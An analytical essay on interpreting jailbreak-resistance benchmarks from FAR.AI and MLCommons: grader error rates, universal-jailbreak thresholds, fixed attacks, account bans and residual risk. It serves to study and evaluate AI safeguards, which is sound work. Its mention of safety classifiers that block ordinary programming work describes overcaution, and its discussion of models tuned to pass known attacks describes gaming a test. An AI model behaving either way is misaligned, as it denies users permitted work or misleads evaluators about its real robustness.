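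The new gap is also not evidence of progress. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), which reports results from the previous version, found that under attack the share of safe answers across 39 models fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a gap of nearly 20 points, and that all 39 did worse. Since then, MLCommons has changed the models, prompts, attacks and grader, and the three smaller models in the new version still have a gap of about the old size.

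Both versions of the benchmark mainly measure resistance to known attacks that don't adapt to the model's replies, and the new one uses only single messages. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares attack success rates for single messages and longer conversations on the same models. The rates differed by as much as 55 percentage points, with some models more vulnerable to single messages and others to conversations. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that doesn't obviously explain why the models differed in this way.

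### When the grader is wrong

These tests produce too many answers for people to read, so another language model usually decides which ones are harmful. FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as harmful only if it scored at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance, and at least 0.5 for content.

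To check the grader, FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. In the final labels, the grader had missed 58 of 246 real successes for the attacker (23.6%) and wrongly flagged 8 of 354 failures (2.3%). If those rates held for every attack, the measured success rate would be

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

where *p* is the attack's true success rate, *m* is the grader's miss rate and *f* is the rate at which it flags failures as successes. An attack that truly worked 90% of the time would score 0.9 × 0.764 + 0.1 × 0.023, or about 69%. It would therefore fall short of the 75% that FAR.AI requires of a universal jailbreak. To reach 75%, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time.

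The grader's errors matter most for biology, where it missed a third of the real successes and made no false flags. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even a perfect attack would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten of them passed 75% for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, some of the attacks that fell short on the newer models may have worked better than their scores suggest. FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks on any of the four current models. This is probably partly due to better defences, since all four APIs rejected at least 80% of plain biology requests, and it could be partly due to the grader.

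The 23.6% figure may also be too low for the full set of results. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, FAR.AI labelled about equal numbers of answers that the grader had flagged and answers it hadn't. Of the 206 unflagged answers, 58 (28%) were real successes. If the grader flagged only one answer in ten in a full run, and was wrong about the same share of each group, it would miss about 72% of the real successes. The miss rate depends on the share of answers the grader flags, so a rate from a balanced sample can't be assumed to hold for a full run.

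FAR.AI's way of resolving disagreements also tends to lower the error rates. Reviewers rechecked all 84 answers on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They changed 18 of the human labels, which cut the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. But they didn't recheck the answers on which the human and the grader had agreed, so the review could only remove apparent errors.

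The grader's miss rate can't be measured for the best-defended models, because the final labels showed no real successes among the 100 answers sampled from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A grader that missed every success on these models would have produced the same table. FAR.AI argues that grader errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the error rates are similar. The rates are similar for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok (23.0%), but the most important comparison is between those two and the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer could measure the missing rate by giving the grader harmful answers from a version of its model without safeguards and counting how many the grader misses.

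MLCommons has the opposite problem. Its grader missed 16.4% of unsafe answers in a human-labelled set and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. By the formula above, a grader with these error rates would flag at least 37.9% of answers, even if all were safe. In the benchmark itself, it flagged only 18.65% of answers under attack, so its false-positive rate there must have been much lower. FAR.AI's baseline shows the same mismatch on a smaller scale. At a false-positive rate of 2.3%, 3,600 harmless answers from one model would produce about 80 false flags, but for three of the four models at most one request failed.

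A grader's error rate depends on which answers it grades, and neither of these sets resembles the answers in the main test closely enough to be used to correct the scores. Maple and colleagues therefore warn against treating the rates of unsafe answers they report as precise. They consider the grader stable enough to rank models, but concede that its errors may not cancel out if it misjudges some models' answers more often than others'.

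Graders may also use different criteria. MLCommons counts most kinds of answer as unsafe if they present a harmful act as acceptable, even if they give no practical help, while FAR.AI counts only answers with usable detail. Some of the answers counted in MLCommons' 18.65% would be useless to an attacker, though a company choosing a customer-service assistant might reasonably want to avoid them.

### A minimum that proves little when a model passes

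FAR.AI has turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered attack of the listed kinds from reliably getting practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. According to FAR.AI, a model that fails has a weakness its developer could fix, because other developers already defend against the same attacks. A model that passes has withstood these attacks but may still be insecure.

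The asymmetry makes sense because one working jailbreak is enough to demonstrate a weakness, while 1,500 failed attempts leave more than 100 million combinations untried. FAR.AI also used only fixed attacks, so a pass is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker. The test doesn't count an attack that works on 70% of requests as universal, though most attackers would find it very useful.

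The evidence that failures are fixable is good but incomplete. Two of the four models resisted every attack, so strong defences against these attacks exist. FAR.AI thinks those defences took more than a year of repeated improvement, so a developer starting now may not catch up quickly. The Standard also sets no limit on refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would meet it. Fable 5 passes with classifiers that sometimes block ordinary programming work. A developer might accept a somewhat higher risk to avoid this, and the test can't show whether that choice is reasonable.

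The main argument for a shared minimum is that attackers can choose between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its own predecessor, which shows improvement but not whether the model is secure. A government could require the minimum for software it buys, or use the results to decide which models most need expensive testing. A minimum would also be much easier to agree on than a full safety case, because nobody has to estimate the number of terrorists or the damage from an attack.

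The main argument against relying on a high score is that developers may train to the test. A developer could teach a model to recognize the usual wording of the 67 techniques without making it any better at recognizing harmful requests in other wordings. The score would improve, but attacking the model with a new method would be hardly any more difficult. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can also tune models against a published grader, so MLCommons keeps both its attacks and its grader's configuration secret. MLCommons still takes its harmful prompts from a public practice set, but plans to switch to a private one.

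FAR.AI has withheld operational details from the public and kept some attacks back, but it gave the developers an unredacted report so they could fix what it found. If it repeats the same attacks next year, some of the improvement will come from developers having seen them. That improvement would still have some value, because a minimum is meant to get developers to block common attacks, and a model that really resisted all 100 million combinations would be harder to misuse.

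Testers can check for narrow training by reporting old and new attacks separately. Suppose attacks that a developer has already seen succeed 2% of the time and new attacks succeed 30% of the time, although both groups worked equally well on older models. Most of the good score would then reflect familiarity with the test. Revising the Standard regularly, as FAR.AI intends, would also help check for narrow training, but only if each version includes attacks that no developer has seen.

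### Why a resistant model can still be risky

Even a very good result under attack doesn't show that the remaining risk is low. A service that stops 99% of 50,000 harmful requests lets 500 through, while one that stops only 90% of 200 lets 20 through. The second service has the worse score but gives out far fewer harmful answers, and the difference in risk could be even larger if the first has the more capable model.

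A low score doesn't always mean high risk. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, notes that a developer can sometimes argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. A weak model that answers every question about viruses would score very low on a baseline test, but it would give an attacker nothing beyond what is in a textbook. For a more capable model, the developer needs to estimate the risk, for example with the uplift model.

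Goel and colleagues say that their grades don't assess risk because an attacker needs to succeed only once, and they suggest that any failure rate above zero might be nearly as risky as any other. This is nearly true when one answer is enough and repeated attempts take little effort and carry no penalty. If a system stops 99.9% of attempts, an attacker whose software makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the provider bans the account after 20 attempts, that chance falls to about 2% per account. The claim is too strong for a project that needs a hundred answers, because a lower success rate then means more work and more chances of detection.

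The risk can also rise while the reported score stays the same. AISI expects that new ways of evading safeguards will appear after release and that more people will try them, so a pre-release score can soon be out of date.

### Questions to ask about a reported score

Anyone reading a safeguard score can learn a lot from seven questions. The table applies them to FAR.AI's study and the current MLCommons benchmark.

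| Question | *AI Security Leaderboard* | MLCommons v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Which requests? | 360 about weapons and cyberattacks, half openly harmful and half technical | 264 in 11 categories, chosen partly because most systems answered them safely |
| Whose traffic? | Testers' requests only | Testers' requests only |
| What threshold? | A universal jailbreak works on at least 75% of a domain's requests | Each answer is safe or unsafe; grades compare a model with a reference model |
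| How many tries? | Ten per plain request, and one harmful answer is a failure | One per plain prompt |
| Adaptive or fixed attacks? | Fixed, some with scripted follow-up messages | Fixed single messages |
| Whole system or bare model? | Providers' own APIs, including their filters | Downloadable models on another company's servers |
| Bans on or off? | Not stated | No account history, since each prompt is a separate interaction |

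FAR.AI's results are fairly strong evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist careless misuse, since both models stopped almost every plain request in five dangerous domains, even after ten tries. The evidence about determined attackers is weaker, because the study used a fixed set of attacks and nobody knows how many successes the grader missed on these models. The study can't show that the remaining risk is low, because it includes no real traffic and doesn't measure how much the models' answers would help an attacker.

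Because information about bans is missing, the results could understate or overstate how hard a real attack would be. If the providers banned none of FAR.AI's accounts, a real attacker might find the search harder than the researchers did. If they banned some, part of a model's apparent resistance could come from account controls that an attacker with a supply of stolen accounts could avoid.

The same questions apply to developers' own figures. OpenAI's 59% refusal rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity attack tests measures how often the model itself refused. Treating it as a score for the whole system would make GPT-5.6 Sol look easy to misuse, because it leaves out the requests that the API blocks. When FAR.AI tested the same model through OpenAI's API, the API rejected 81% of the technical cyber requests and 94% of the openly harmful ones before the model could answer, and none of the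 fixed attacks was universal. The two tests used different requests, so their results can't be combined into one figure, but they show that a model's refusal rate can be a poor measure of how well the whole system resists misuse.
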